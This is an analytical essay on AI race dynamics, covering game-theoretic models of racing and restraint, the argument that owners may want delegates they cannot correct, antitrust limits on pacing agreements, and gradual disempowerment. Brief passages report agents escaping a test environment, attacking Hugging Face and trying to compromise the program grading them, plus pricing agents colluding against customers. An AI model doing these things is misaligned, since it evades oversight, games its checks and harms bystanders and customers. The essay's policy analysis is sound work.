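Banning threats would not be simple, because Tennenholtz's peaceful program is a threat too. It keeps the other developer careful because it will go fast if the code does not match. It differs from the extortionate program in what it demands, and the parties may disagree about what is fair. Any automatic penalty also needs a reliable trigger. If a treaty enforcer punished violations at once, a mistake by its inspector would create a danger like that of Critch's Flash War. Delaying the penalty so that both sides could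 examine the evidence would give a cheat more time to get ahead.

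## Would competition make people deploy less careful or less corrigible systems anyway?

An obedient AI system takes only as much care as its orders require. A company that fears losing a race can tell its assistant to skip a test or stop seeking approval, as the boards in Critch's story told their automated chief executives. It can also order the assistant to help build a faster system that never asks for approval. A commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an online forum post about AI that serves only its creators, expected people to do much the same, calling continued alignment "a costly constraint that forfeits the race to the bottom".

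The comment doesn't estimate how much owners lose by keeping the constraint. They will give it up more readily if a hastier system gains them a lot and if their rivals respond by backing down instead of hurrying too.

### Telling a manager to value sales

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked what owners of competing firms would tell their managers to do. John Vickers published an early answer in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out a fuller one in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). They found that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by telling the manager to care about something else as well, a result economists call *strategic delegation*.

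Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 30 to make, and the price is 60 minus the total number of units they sell. Each owner has a manager who decides how many units to sell and follows instructions exactly. If both owners tell their managers to maximize profit, each manager sells 10 units, the price is 40 and each firm earns 100. Neither manager can earn more by selling a different number, because a firm that sells *x* units while its rival sells 10 earns *x*(20 − *x*), which is highest at 10.

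Now the first owner tells her manager to give a quarter of the weight to sales revenue and the rest to profit. The manager acts as if a unit cost 22.5 instead of 30, because costs don't affect a quarter of his score. The rival's manager knows about this instruction and expects the extra units to push the price down, so he cuts output to 7.5 units. The first firm sells 15 units and earns 112.5, the most its owner can get by changing the weights.

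The second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's, both give sales a fifth of the weight, and each firm sells 12 units.

| Managers' instructions | First firm sells | Second firm sells | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first also values sales | 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
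| Both also value sales | 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 |

An owner who went back to asking for pure profit while the rival's manager still valued sales would earn only 64, so neither owner gains by going back alone. Both managers have obeyed perfectly, yet each owner earns 28 less than when both asked for profit. Customers gain, since the price falls from 40 to 36. In an AI race, the equivalent instruction would be to value speed for its own sake, and the extra speed would increase the risk for everyone.

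### Why an owner might want a delegate it cannot correct

The first owner's extra profit depends on the rival cutting back, so the rival has to know about the instruction. Fershtman and Judd point out that each owner would want its instructions to be common knowledge. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts cannot influence a rival in this way when principal and agent have the same preferences and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between them. He found that they sometimes can when those conditions fail. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists*, a study of how manufacturers use distributors, similarly concludes that the strategic effect disappears unless firms can credibly rule out hidden side agreements.

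The owner must also be unable to change the instruction later. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, the first owner would earn more by privately telling her manager to sell 11.25, which earns about 127 instead of 112.5. A rival who expects this has no reason to cut back to 7.5. Both firms end up selling 10 and earning 100, as if the owner had never given the instruction.

Commitments made through a corrigible assistant are less credible because it follows the latest order, which its principal can change in private. An owner who wants a rival to back down may therefore prefer a system that refuses new orders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people more reason to delegate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that even if developers modify an agent so that it must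 take some action, its user can still defeat the commitment by shutting the agent down.

The same inflexibility can support restraint. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) responds to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition may favour systems that behave responsibly when it is useful but remain free to do other profitable things. It studies a prisoner's dilemma in which people choose which AI will act for them, and argues that built-in restrictions can work as commitments and sustain cooperation that private preferences could not. Its example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for model behaviour, some of which neither users nor developers building on the models can override. The company that supplies the model sets these restrictions, so a customer cannot quietly remove them, but a leading developer in an AI race supplies its own models and could.

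An owner can sometimes make a commitment while keeping its assistant corrigible. For example, it could place money or computing capacity in escrow, controlled by a very simple program that releases it only on agreed conditions. This suits a promise to pay a penalty, but it would be much harder to put a whole research effort under the control of such a program.

### Do rivals back down?

Strategic delegation is profitable because the rival sells less when it faces an aggressive manager. In the race game at *q* = 10%, the rival doesn't back off in this way. A developer that learns its rival has irrevocably committed to going fast still prefers to go fast, since it gets 1 that way and 0 by being careful. So while each developer has a reason to order haste, it gains nothing by making the order permanent.

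Permanent orders are more tempting when the other side would back down. In the earlier dispute over computing capacity, a government whose delegate could not back down would get 7 if the other delegate did. An AI race may resemble that dispute if a weaker developer would give up once it was sure it could not win.

Fershtman and Judd found that the advice to owners can reverse. When two firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each manager responds to a rival's higher price by raising his own. Each owner then tells the manager to put less emphasis on sales, so prices rise and both owners earn more. Delegation can therefore make rivals more or less aggressive, depending on how each reacts to the other.

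Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that when one developer in an AI race hurries, others will hurry too, and they treat this as one of the main reasons not to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence for their view. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. According to the study, attitudes to risk alone do not explain the pattern.

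If real developers behave similarly, a leader that orders more speed will push its rival into taking more risks and gain little of the advantage that the first owner enjoyed. That weakens the case for a hasty delegate that nobody can correct, but it doesn't stop the two sides from speeding up together. The participants also played an idealised game, with no assistant to tell them where their choices were leading and no risk of dying if they chose badly.

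Fershtman and Judd's effect also fades as the number of firms grows. With two firms in the example, the managers act as if a unit cost 24. With ten firms, they would act as if it cost about 27.3, much closer to the true 30. But only a few developers compete at the frontier of AI, and each one's behaviour matters to the others, so this offers little reassurance there.

### How much does carelessness gain?

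Christiano's main objection to Critch was that preserving human values would put people at only a slight competitive disadvantage. In the discussion under Critch's 2021 post, he illustrated this with an economy in which people reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one person reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

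The loss is smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the 95% saver's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900. Their share of the economy is then 69% of its starting level.

If someone instead reinvests 50%, their wealth still grows about 105-fold, but their share falls to about 1% of its starting value. They would be far richer than before but have almost no influence over what everyone else did.

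Christiano thought people could remain safe and keep their present quality of life on a small part of such an economy. He also noted that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this gap does, and that losses in war would be even larger. On his account, competition over saving works too slowly to do much harm, unless aligning individual systems takes a lot of resources.

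Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he was worried about the early years of advanced AI. His argument used the two cultures described earlier, A and B, and the business-minded subculture inside A, which he called A′. In his scenario, A′ grows too gradually for the leaders of A and B to call a meeting about it. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer control A′.

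B then needs more influence, and Critch expected that copying A′ or investing in it would be the easiest way to get it. This would spread organisations like A′ through both cultures. He believed these organisations would cooperate easily, drawing on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than mixed ones. A′ would also have an incentive to convince B that it was harmless.

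Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage once copying it had become the best way to gain influence, but he asked how it could have reached that position. In the savings calculation, the pressure to copy A′ depends on the size of its advantage. If caring about human values is like saving 95% instead of 99%, B keeps more than two thirds of its share through a 10,000-fold expansion and has no urgent need to copy anyone. If it is like saving 50%, B has to copy A′ or become irrelevant. Critch's scenario requires a gap closer to the 50% case, at least for a while. Critch expected small advantages from faster and more productive methods, such as fully automated companies, to add up to such a gap over time, but he gave no figure for it.

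Part of that speed would come from cutting human review, since Critch thought slow meetings with the board made a company uncompetitive. An hour of review adds 10% to the time for a task that takes an AI system ten hours. It doubles the total time if a later system does the task in one hour, and makes it eleven times as long if the task takes six minutes. So a fixed amount of review causes a proportionally larger delay as AI gets faster, even if the cost of feeding and housing people becomes trivial.

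An aligned system helps only if people trust it enough to check it less. A company could review one six-minute task in a hundred, which would bring the extra time back down to 10%. This is reasonable unless a single unchecked task could do permanent damage, and managers under pressure may not know which tasks are that dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers are already giving up safety for speed. It cites prominent safety researchers, including members of an OpenAI safety team, who left leading AI companies in 2024 and said that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. These researchers had seen the decisions from inside, but they were also unhappy enough to resign, and their accounts don't show how much time the companies saved or how much risk they added.

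The size of the prize matters as much as the length of the delay. In the economy Christiano describes, a slightly slower competitor ends up with a somewhat smaller share. But if second place is worth nothing, a developer that works 5% more slowly on a two-year project finishes more than five weeks late and loses the whole prize to a rival that finishes on time.

In the race game, Christiano's view amounts to a smaller *g*. Suppose a lone fast developer takes only 1 from its rival instead of 3. At *q* = 10%, the developer still loses 2 from the added risk of going fast, which outweighs the gain of 1. Both developers are then better off being careful whatever the other does, and the race ends without a treaty. A winner-take-all contest makes *g* larger, no matter how small the alignment tax is.

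### Would better alignment just bring the release forward?

Making AI easier to align could also have less effect than it seems, because developers can respond by releasing systems sooner. Critch and Christiano argued about this in 2020 when discussing research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch thought companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. If so, research that gets a system to that level faster would lead to an earlier release and leave the released system about as reliable as before.

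Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities. They might release a system once its combined reliability and speed were high enough. In that case, better reliability research would lead them to release a more reliable but somewhat slower system.

Suppose a system starts with a reliability of 60 and a speed of 50, and each rises by 10 points a year. A company that waits for a reliability of 80 releases it after two years. So does a company that waits for a combined score of 150, because the system then scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. Now suppose better research makes reliability rise by 20 points a year instead.

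| Company's rule | Release date before | Release date after | Reliability at release before | Reliability at release after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of at least 80 | 2 years | 1 year | 80 | 80 |
| Reliability plus speed of at least 150 | 2 years | 1 year 4 months | 80 | 87 |

The system is released earlier under both rules, but only Christiano's rule also makes it safer. Another drawback of Critch's rule is that governments have a year less to prepare.

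Christiano later said that Critch's story did not fit a fixed threshold, because the companies in the Production Web adopt less reliably aligned systems to gain capability. Critch replied that companies' threshold would be low by default, because they would want a system reliable enough to protect their own competitive position, which could be much less reliable than humanity needs to survive. Christiano and Critch did not take the question further, partly because so much about companies' plans is confidential.

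Critch's reply makes his rule easier to reconcile with competition, but it also means that a rival can push the threshold down. In the example, a company that lowered its standard from 80 to 70 would gain a year at the original pace of alignment research, but only six months at the faster pace. So even if companies do use a threshold, alignment research makes it less tempting to lower it. The simple version of Critch's model leaves out this benefit.

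### What formal models of the race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

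A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). When *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

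Halving the enmity removes the risk in this case, because both teams then choose complete safety. Adding competitors increases the risk. With five teams at full enmity, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

A high *μ* means that differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Cheaper alignment has the same effect as a higher *μ*, because precautions then cost less relative to the differences in capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams at full enmity:

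| What the teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 2 | *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 10% |

The right-hand column is the closest the model comes to Christiano's position. Precautions that barely slow a team down greatly reduce the danger. But when the teams know everyone's capability, a risk of about 10% remains, because two teams are sometimes almost level and the leader then cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead.

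The table also shows that teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. This counts against the hope that honest AI analysts will calm a race by telling each side where it stands. Armstrong and colleagues found the result surprising, but they did not recommend secrecy in every case, because sharing information can build trust, which reduces enmity.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion through a different argument. In its model, each actor suffers the same loss from a disaster whoever causes it, so that loss cancels out when the actor decides whether to move first. Suppose a developer believes that somebody will soon launch a system with a 20% chance of disaster, and that launching first would carry the same risk. Its expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so only the prize affects its choice.

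In the race game, by contrast, each fast developer adds its own 10% to the danger, so a developer that holds back makes everyone safer, including itself. Which model fits better depends on whether restraint lowers the risk or only changes who takes it. An honest adviser could help if its principal had wrongly assumed that a disaster was equally likely whatever the principal did.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience about the future, disregard for the danger to others, and the desire to win. The race game includes the last two but not impatience. At *q* = 10%, a fast developer ignores the loss of 2 that it imposes on its rival and gains 3 by getting ahead. Better alignment mainly reduces the danger. It doesn't change the value of winning, which a deal to share the prize does reduce.

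*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the most direct test of whether rivals could slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and the risk does not fall as that gap grows. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

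Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Keeping pace forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profits. Racing forever would be worth 20 times if it were safe, but a constant disaster rate of 5% a year reduces that to 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.05), which is also 10. At any higher disaster rate, both firms would do better to keep pace.

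That comparison alone doesn't predict what the firms will do, because a firm that keeps pace may still be tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and keeping pace is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

Intent-aligned assistants could help most in that middle range, where firms can show restraint without an outside enforcer if each has good reason to expect the others to hold back. Assistants acting as advisers and negotiators might provide that reason. When the risk is low, the same assistants would correctly tell each firm that racing is in its interest. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, although racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

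Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. They can use information about a rival only to judge how much risk they need to take. When firms can respond, they can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, and fear of that response helps keep both slow. AI developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide.

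The model may understate the danger from firms that have fallen behind. When the firms keep pace in the model, a trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up, which is harmless because only the most advanced system creates any danger. People who fell behind in the experiment also tried to catch up, by choosing Unsafe more often. A real developer in second place might likewise skip its tests, and its system could be dangerous even if it was not the most capable in the world.

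## Can human institutions use the help, and do they want to?

Aligned assistants can advise, bargain and inspect, but people still have to act on the results. The optimistic view therefore assumes that the people in charge want to avoid a disaster more than they want to win, and that there are few enough of them to strike a deal (Shulman assumed a handful of governments). It also assumes that the law lets them talk to each other, and that they can make their own companies, agencies and software keep to what they agree. In the longer run, institutions must also keep serving people as AI does more of the work.

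### Leaders who gain by racing

A real company has executives, shareholders and staff, and its decisions affect millions of outsiders. These people don't share the gains and losses equally, but the race game represents each developer as one person with one payoff.

Suppose *q* is 20%. Going fast then gains the company 3 from its rival but loses it 4 through added risk, so the company should be careful. But suppose its chief executive, who shares in the company's payoff, also gets a private benefit worth 2 if it goes fast, perhaps a bonus or a place in history. Racing then leaves the company 1 worse off and him 1 better off. An intent-aligned assistant that takes orders from him will help him race, and may help him persuade the board. An assistant that worked for the shareholders would also be intent-aligned, but it would advise against racing.

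A leader may also have less to lose than everyone else. If he expects the disaster to come after he leaves office and counts only half of *L*, his expected loss from the added risk is 2 instead of 4, and he races even without a bonus. Shulman answers that the adviser would tell him he was going to die too, which is a strong answer where it is true. If *L* is 60, the expected loss is 12, and a private benefit of 2 hardly matters. Private motives do more damage when the danger is small or distant, or when leaders expect to survive it.

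Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing serves no nation's self-interest. Even if they are right, the national interest restrains a leader only if voters, legislators or colleagues can hold him to it.

The private stakes in the AI industry are large. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Investors pay for growth, which gives companies a reason to move fast, but a listing can also make a company cautious. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes act out of prudence when unsure of the markets' support.

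### Serving society instead of the user

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an online forum post, proposes that developers build AI systems to follow shared values instead of their users' intentions. It argues that users want conflicting things, and that their AI systems would act on those conflicts too fast for any human procedure to settle them. An AI could not settle them either, because the losing side would not accept its ruling. Under the proposal, people would decide the shared values through democratic procedures and update them regularly. In one version, the systems would learn these values from legislation, regulations and court opinions.

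The post also argues that solving intent alignment first might leave the world in more danger than before. People who already had a loyal and very capable assistant would lose power if systems loyal to society replaced it, so they would have a reason to obstruct the change. Their advantage over everyone else would keep growing in the meantime.

One commenter replied that strong intent alignment already accounts for society's interests, because almost every request carries an unstated condition that the AI should not disrupt the social order. Someone who asks for a cloned strawberry, for example, also wants traffic to keep moving. This is convincing for ordinary tasks. But as another comment pointed out, many people do want to disrupt the social order or harm others, and an executive racing competitors at least accepts the harm.

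The main objection to the proposal is that someone has to decide what society wants. Suppose a country has three equal groups that rank three policies differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Pause | Careful | Fast |
| **Group B** | Careful | Fast | Pause |
| **Group C** | Fast | Pause | Careful |

Two thirds of the people prefer pausing to being careful, two thirds prefer being careful to going fast, and two thirds prefer going fast to pausing. Whatever the country does, a majority would rather do something else. If the first vote is between pausing and being careful, pausing wins and then loses to going fast. If the first vote is between being careful and going fast, being careful wins and then loses to pausing. So an AI that follows the majority in effect follows whoever sets the order of the votes.

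Großmann objects that a proposal to align AI with principles from a fair process only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He adds that AI systems can change the values they are supposed to follow. A system as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could shift a majority's opinion and then act on the new opinion.

Societies had these difficulties long before AI, and they still pass laws that the losing side mostly obeys. A body of law is also a more definite target than "what society wants", and legislatures can amend it.

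A more serious limit is that the proposal does little about rivalry between countries. The post relies on democratic institutions that it describes as well developed in the United States, and China has its own laws. If each country's systems served its own society, and each society faced the payoffs of the race game at *q* = 10%, both countries would still go fast. Serving society would remove the chief executive's bonus as a reason to race, but not the advantage one country gains over the other. A system that served both countries would remove that advantage, but it would resemble the jointly controlled treaty enforcer, and the governments would first have to agree to build it.

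### Are rivals allowed to agree?

Companies face a legal obstacle that governments don't. The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as such an agreement, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The question became urgent in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for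 regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. Within days, a lawsuit accused four developers of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI developers can probably already discuss safety with each other lawfully. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Current and former officials said much the same, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement by the two agencies that companies could generally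 share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement covers matters such as threat signatures and defences, so it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Lawyers disagree about that harder case. Bergmayer says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the developers created their own legal problem by what they said, and should have proposed joint safety protocols that happened to delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He thinks the law already protects such agreements through the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can allow a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project.

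The race game gives Lawrence some support, since two careful developers get 10 between them and two fast ones get only 2. But a judge would have to accept someone's estimate of *q*, and a cartel could invent a danger to justify higher prices. In the European Union, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required and, according to Clubic, were fined about $1 billion for it. AI developers with a shared safety standard could likewise end up doing no more than it requires.

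The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, whom it quotes anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One warned that regulators may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. That expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would endanger the public.

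Guidance may not give developers much confidence. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which tell a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A developer that relied on such a letter to slow down for two years could not be sure the letter would last, and the letter would not stop customers from suing.

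In the race game, a deal to be careful is worth 4 to each developer. If losing an antitrust case would reduce a developer's payoff by 16, a more than one-in-four chance of losing makes the deal unattractive. The law then helps keep the race going, even though both developers want to stop and could trust each other to do so.

AI could help with part of this problem. An AI inspector that reported only a verdict would let rivals confirm each other's safety tests without exchanging business plans, which is one of antitrust officials' concerns. Officials could still object that the agreement restricts output. They also have some reason to distrust AI negotiators, since Anthropic's pricing agents colluded against their customers.

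Antitrust law is a serious problem for a formal pact between companies, but much less of one for safety talks or a slowdown that governments impose. If a government orders every developer to slow down, the companies don't need an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this approach, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need an agreement either, since each watches the other and holds back, and American antitrust law generally allows companies to make similar decisions independently.

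### Can leaders make their own side comply?

A government that promises restraint has to know what its companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the US and China to warn each other of AI accidents, each would first need domestic rules requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other.

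Governments have strong powers over companies when they choose to use them. On 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's control over its AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without approval. It creates no new offence and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but prosecutors can use it to decide which companies to charge.

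The companies have had trouble controlling their own software. In the July attack, about 1,200 agents escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they also tried to compromise the program grading them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

The optimists seem to be right that better intent alignment would help a great deal here. If agents stay within their instructions, a company can keep a promise to its government, and the government can keep a promise to its rival. But an official or soldier who always obeys will also carry out terrible orders.

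### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence governments and companies openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these institutions can't function without their labour, taxes and cooperation. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

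In the American economy, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies do well by making what people want. If AI takes over most of the work, income will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what former workers want.

The same could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can pay off the elites and the army without taxing the population much, and they tend to give ordinary people less of a say. In contrast, states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

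A simple budget shows how the incentive could change. Suppose a government takes 30% of the country's output and cares only about its revenue. Schools and courts cost it 8 units, and without them people would produce half as much.

| | People produce | Machines produce | Government revenue | Saved by closing schools and courts | Revenue lost by closing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 70 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 10.5 |
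| After automation | 20 | 380 | 120 | 8 | 3 |

Before automation, the government keeps the schools and courts open out of self-interest. Afterwards, it gains 5 by closing them, even though it is four times as rich and could easily afford them.

A government also relies on its police and soldiers for force, so it has to avoid harming their families too badly, since they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force that was perfectly intent-aligned with the government would not rebel, stand aside or refuse orders, so it would remove this check more completely than unreliable machines would.

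Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but can no longer influence where their society is going. In the more severe one, they can't afford necessities because machines use land, energy and raw materials more profitably. Neither outcome requires any AI system to seek power or disobey.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop this even if they saw it coming. A country could try to protect workers' incomes by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of those profits on influencing its politics and culture. Decision-makers who insisted on keeping people involved would lose out to those who didn't. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

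An optimist can reply that rights don't depend on usefulness. Retired people produce little, yet they vote and own property, and politicians compete for their support. In the budget example, a government that has to win elections would lose office if it closed the schools, however little tax the parents paid. If citizens owned the machines, through shares or a public fund, they would still have an income and the companies would still answer to them.

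Aligned advisers would make these rights easier to use. They could explain a thousand-page bill to a voter in a few minutes, point out a clause that weakened her rights, and put her in touch with others who objected. Norway is an encouraging but limited comparison. It has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most of its people still work and pay taxes. Retired people are a limited comparison too, because they live in societies that working people keep running.

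Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They think elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. An automated state could also predict protests and stop them before they grow. The voter's adviser may be fully aligned with her intent, but the ministry's systems are aligned with the ministry's and probably have far more computing power. Intent alignment helps both sides, so it leaves the balance of power between them unchanged or shifts it towards whoever can afford more help.

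The reply works best early in the change, while people still have the economic power to defend their rights. Voters who secured a share in the machines before their labour lost its value would be in a much stronger position than those who asked for one afterwards. But voters might feel little urgency then, because those early years could be prosperous.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. The criticism is fair, since falling demand, unrest or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue from historical comparisons and incentives. They make a strong case that people would lose one source of influence, but a less convincing case that people would lose the others too.

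### What the companies did in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Holland & Knight, it also slowed its broader development and paused work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI seems to have acted because of the danger, and it did not wait for its rivals to stop too. In the race game, the attack probably raised OpenAI's estimate of *q*. This supports the optimists' claim that a developer will slow down once it sees a danger clearly. But a developer can pause briefly after an embarrassing accident without losing much, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a long pause let a competitor overtake it.

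Amodei also gave the attack as a reason for his proposal of 12 September. His other reason was that developers now use AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between generations, so safety research falls behind. He proposed three steps, starting with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined his call the same day.

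The proposal fits the race game quite well. Each developer would prefer shared restraint to a race, so each has reason to endorse a slowdown that applies to everyone. But a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing one, and it would have the same reason to do so if it meant to keep racing. Admitting outside evaluators is better evidence of good faith, because a company with something to hide would have a lot to lose by letting them in.

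*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called it a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules. Accounts of the request's scope also differed. Amodei had written of a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

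Fear of disaster and hope of protection from competitors would each lead an established company to ask for a joint slowdown, so we can't tell from the request alone which motive mattered more.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This may well be true when the product endangers the customer. But the agents attacked Hugging Face, a bystander, during a test, before customers had a product they could refuse to buy. In the race game, customers might make a company take more of its own loss into account, but they give it no reason to consider its rival's loss.

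### What the governments did

In late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The governments used different names for the talks because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

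The shared danger appears to have led to the talks, but competition limited them. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides would also compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plan included no commitment to slow development. On 16 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

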